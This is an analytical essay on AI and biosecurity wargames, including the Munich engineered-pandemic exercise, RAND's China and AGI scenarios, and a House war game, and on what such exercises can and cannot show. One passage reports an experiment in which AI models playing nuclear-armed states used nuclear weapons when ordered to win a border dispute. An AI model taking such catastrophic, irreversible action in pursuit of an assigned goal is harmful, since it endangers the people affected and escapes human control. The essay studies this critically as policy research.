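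In the scenario, an apocalyptic group in the fictional country of Ankovia poses as a biotechnology start-up. Its trained scientists use biological design tools to engineer a virus, which the group releases, hoping to survive on a well-stocked rural compound. The scenario begins on 15 July 2026, with nearly 55,000 cases in 13 countries and signs that the virus was engineered. By 12 August there are more than 363,000 cases, and investigators have identified the group. The last stage is set in August 2027, when the world has recorded more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths, and a vaccine is only starting to reach people.

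These numbers come from a model that staff at the consultancy Deloitte built for the exercise. In the model, each infected person at first infects 2.4 others. Distancing and masks reduce that by 40%, to 1.44, so the outbreak keeps growing. If the designers had assumed a 60% reduction, each person would have infected 0.96 others and the outbreak would have shrunk. They also assumed that no vaccine would arrive for 400 days and that the world would then give 4 million doses a day, a rate at which vaccinating everyone would take more than five years. These assumptions are defensible, since several drew on Covid-19, but the death toll follows from them and is not a forecast. The players could not have reduced it, because the scenario was scripted to the end.

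For the last stage, the players became members of an international commission on the origins of the virus. They judged six ways to stop people from misusing biological design tools:

| Measure | The players' view |
|---|---|
| Managed access, which limits powerful tools to approved users | The most promising: moderately to highly effective, feasible and unlikely to hold back science |
| Incentives, such as making safeguards a condition of research grants | Favourable, especially within a single country |
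| Screening built into the tools | Medium to high effectiveness, but only medium feasibility because the technology is immature |
| Codes of conduct | Easy to adopt, but doubtful against a determined attacker |
| Legal penalties and sanctions | Sharp division, with doubts that countries could agree on enforcement |
| Controls on training data | The least support, and most players would reject them or consider them only in narrow cases |

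The case against data controls was weaker than the vote suggests. Players objected that public databases already hold vast amounts of biological data, but the proposal covered data that were not yet public or that scientists had not yet produced. Severance and colleagues report little discussion of either kind. Several participants at the Livermore workshop in 2026 expected good experimental data to stay scarce, which would make controls on unpublished and future data valuable.

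Managed access would apply to many design tools built by academic researchers, who usually publish them openly. The players recognised that this tradition would be hard to change. Managed access also would not stop a terrorist from using an older tool that was already available. It would work best for new and much stronger tools, provided developers in both the United States and China adopted it before publishing them.

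No player wanted to wait and see. They thought governments should look for warning signs in scientific supply chains, financial transactions and communications, and should concentrate on the steps where an attacker has to obtain physical materials. They also wanted an official international forum to analyse threats and discuss red lines, but had little interest in creating a new formal regime or giving more work to bodies such as the BWC. A forum that was official, expert and quick would probably have to be a new institution of some kind. Regular talks between Washington and Beijing might be the easiest start, though they would leave out most of the countries that an outbreak would affect.

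Severance and colleagues go further in their own recommendations, which the players did not necessarily endorse. They want governments to fund research on safeguards and create AI safety institutes with biological expertise. They also want more international support for the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI established, so they have an interest in recommending it.

### What Munich left out

When the players discussed state weapons programmes, one argued that states have less need of AI because they rarely lack the experts to make biological weapons. Others thought AI would still make a state's weapons more effective, and that the only way to prevent a government from using it was to influence what the government wanted. Managed access would do almost nothing to stop a state, because its laboratories can build their own tools.

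One participant was more hopeful about relations between rivals, suggesting that AI might help terrorists mainly with attack, because they lack expertise, and states mainly with defence, because they already have it. If so, the danger to the United States and China from third parties will grow faster than the danger from each other, strengthening their shared interest in prevention. The argument depends on states using AI more for vaccines and surveillance than for weapons, and neither government trusts the other to do that.

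Severance and colleagues do not attribute remarks to individuals, so outsiders cannot tell whether Xiao and Tse disagreed with the Americans. Their participation does show that Chinese experts will discuss an AI-made pandemic in some detail. But the scenario was an easy one for them, because the attackers were terrorists from an imaginary country and no one had to consider whether a Chinese or American laboratory was responsible.

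### Exercises in which China is the problem

Players choose different remedies when China is the source of the crisis. RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, which has no outbreak, opens with intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have achieved AGI first and asks the government for support.

Predd and colleagues ran this scenario six times. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or accelerate America's. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an entente with Beijing. All of them had read the same reports and were playing American officials, so their disagreement came from beliefs they already held. Prior beliefs would probably divide officials in a biological crisis too. An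 official who already saw China mainly as a competitor would treat an outbreak there as a threat to contain, while one who feared pandemics more might call Beijing first.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports on seven sessions in which China is the attacker. China spreads propaganda that exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI facilities. The players struggled to establish who was responsible in time to respond. RAND's recommendations include faster attribution, more ways to retaliate, and joint work with allies on export controls and supply chains. This coordinated competitive response is reasonable given the scenario, since players who had just seen China attack American data centres were unlikely to propose a joint laboratory with it.

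Intelligence Rising is a game that researchers connected with the University of Cambridge helped to develop. Players act as states and technology companies racing to build advanced AI, and respond to one another's moves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, a 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. It reports that races tended to be destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but whether those agreements would hold was a recurring problem. Facilitators' impressions are less reliable than recorded measurements, particularly over such a long period, but these results are roughly what a repeated prisoner's dilemma with poor verification would produce.

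### Who plays China?

In RAND's Viral Uplift exercise, players advise an American president, so foreign governments do only what the script requires. Chinese experts took part in the Munich exercise, but as members of an international commission rather than as the Chinese government.

In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives played American officials in a closed war game at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they had to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the attacks were simulated by an AI agent trained on academic research and public information about both countries' cyber strategies. Such an agent can produce a varied and plausible opponent,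 but it draws only on what outsiders have written about China, not on what Chinese leaders fear or would accept in private.

Michael McCaul, the Republican who led the members' participation, concluded that this was the time to gain "a decisive American lead in the AI race". In the exercise's scenario, China already had AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos and was using it during an invasion scare over Taiwan. Members who wanted a larger American lead could easily find support for it in that scenario, but the exercise could not have tested whether a larger lead would calm China or frighten it.

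People can play foreign governments too. FP Analytics (2024), the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, put participants in pairs for a simulation set in December 2025 and expected them to represent the interests of their assigned roles. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how national leaders might behave as AGI spreads. Playing another government is useful practice in thinking about its reasons. But when an American plays a Chinese minister, the player's choices show what Americans believe about Chinese ministers. If the whole group wrongly believes that Beijing would hide an outbreak, the player will hide it, and everyone will become more certain of that mistaken belief.

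Chinese officials playing themselves would know much more, but they might mislead the Americans watching by acting more cooperatively than their government would or by exaggerating its resolve. Xiao's 2026 proposal for joint or parallel exercises offers a partial remedy. If each country ran the same scenario at home and exchanged only its conclusions, officials could speak more freely, though each side could still edit what it shared.

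### How much does the story decide?

The culprit in each scenario matches the remedies rather closely:

| Exercise | Source of the crisis | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Viral Uplift | An accident, followed by a race for similar weapons | Surveillance, monitoring of proliferation and intelligence |
| Munich | An extremist group | Limits on access to design tools, and an international forum |
| Societal Warfare | China | Attribution, retaliation and work with allies |
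| Two Moonshots | A Chinese AGI programme | A split between countering China and seeking an entente |

The pattern is suggestive, but the exercises differed in who took part and what jobs they were given, as well as in who caused the outbreak. Munich's commission proposed safeguards for design tools largely because its task was to prevent their misuse. The table doesn't show how the same players would have reacted to a different scenario.

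A small experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of assigned goals, although its players were AI models. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own goals and avoided war. They avoided it again when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. The researchers ran each version only a few times and did not claim to have proved the cause, and people may respond differently from models. Still, a biological wargame has the same vulnerability, because a Chinese team ordered to take Taiwan would treat a virus very differently from one ordered to protect the Chinese public.

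Researchers could test this with people by giving every group the same outbreak and changing only its stated cause, but they would need more groups than they usually have. Suppose one of five groups told about an accident recommends sanctions on China, compared with four of five told about a Chinese weapon. If the stated cause made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in five.

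Real officials may not learn the culprit for a long time, if ever. The Munich players knew within four weeks of the opening scene, but after nearly seven years nobody has established how Covid-19 began. Clade X, a 2018 American exercise, made the search harder. In slides published by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022), the FBI leads the hunt for an extremist group while foreign intelligence services conduct their own investigations, and a shortage of biological expertise slows the American investigation. An earlier NTI report, written during the first months of Covid-19, warned that fear and mistrust would follow if the world had no swift and credible way to investigate an outbreak's origins.

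The United States and China would be most likely to misjudge each other before they knew who had caused an outbreak, and a scenario that names the culprit early skips much of that period. The danger would be greater during a war. The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes an American defence wargame called CLW-II that ended with military operations under way abroad and a biological incident affecting infrastructure at home. Officials in that position would suspect the enemy, even if the disease had come from a farm.

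### What can the exercises establish?

Exercises are good at revealing where a government has no plan. If senior officials cannot work out which agency should assess a suspicious virus, the government has a problem even if the virus in the exercise is unrealistic. Exercises also show which disagreements will take up time in a crisis. An administration could decide now what evidence would make it treat AI as a game changer, or which acts by another state would justify a response. Shenk and colleagues propose written playbooks for this purpose, which would at least mean that the next group of officials does not have to start these discussions during a deadly outbreak.

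Exercises cannot show how likely a crisis is, because their designers decide in advance that it will happen. Participants in the Munich exercise called their scenario plausible, and several thought it typical of events that security officials take seriously despite an assumed low probability. Their expertise gives that judgement some weight, but the scenario's case counts and 60 million deaths are not evidence for it. The unexplained rarity of real biological attacks is a further reason for caution, since a scenario writer cannot know whether people lack the skill, which AI might supply, or the wish to attack, which it would not.

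Some findings are also close to being assumptions of the games. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* explains that every game in the series presents a future in which AGI has advanced faster than governance. When players then find governance inadequate, this is not evidence about the real world, although their ideas for improving it may be good. Girven says the series, which had reached 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, aims for preparedness, not prediction. Repeating a scenario makes it easier to see which arguments recur, but it does not make the scenario more likely.

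Players in an exercise don't have to pay for what they ask for. The Viral Uplift groups could put surveillance first without closing a laboratory or cutting another programme to fund it. Designers could learn more by giving players a fixed budget to divide between surveillance, vaccines, intelligence and talks with Beijing, so that they have to make trade-offs as Congress does.

The most useful exercise for the American and Chinese governments would begin with an outbreak of unknown origin in a third country. Teams from each government could work separately with the same incomplete evidence, some of it wrongly suggesting that the other side was responsible. Observers would record when each team first considered calling its counterpart, whom it tried to reach and what it was willing to share. The exercise would also be an inexpensive way to test whether anyone with biological expertise would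 answer a call on the planned channel for AI incidents.
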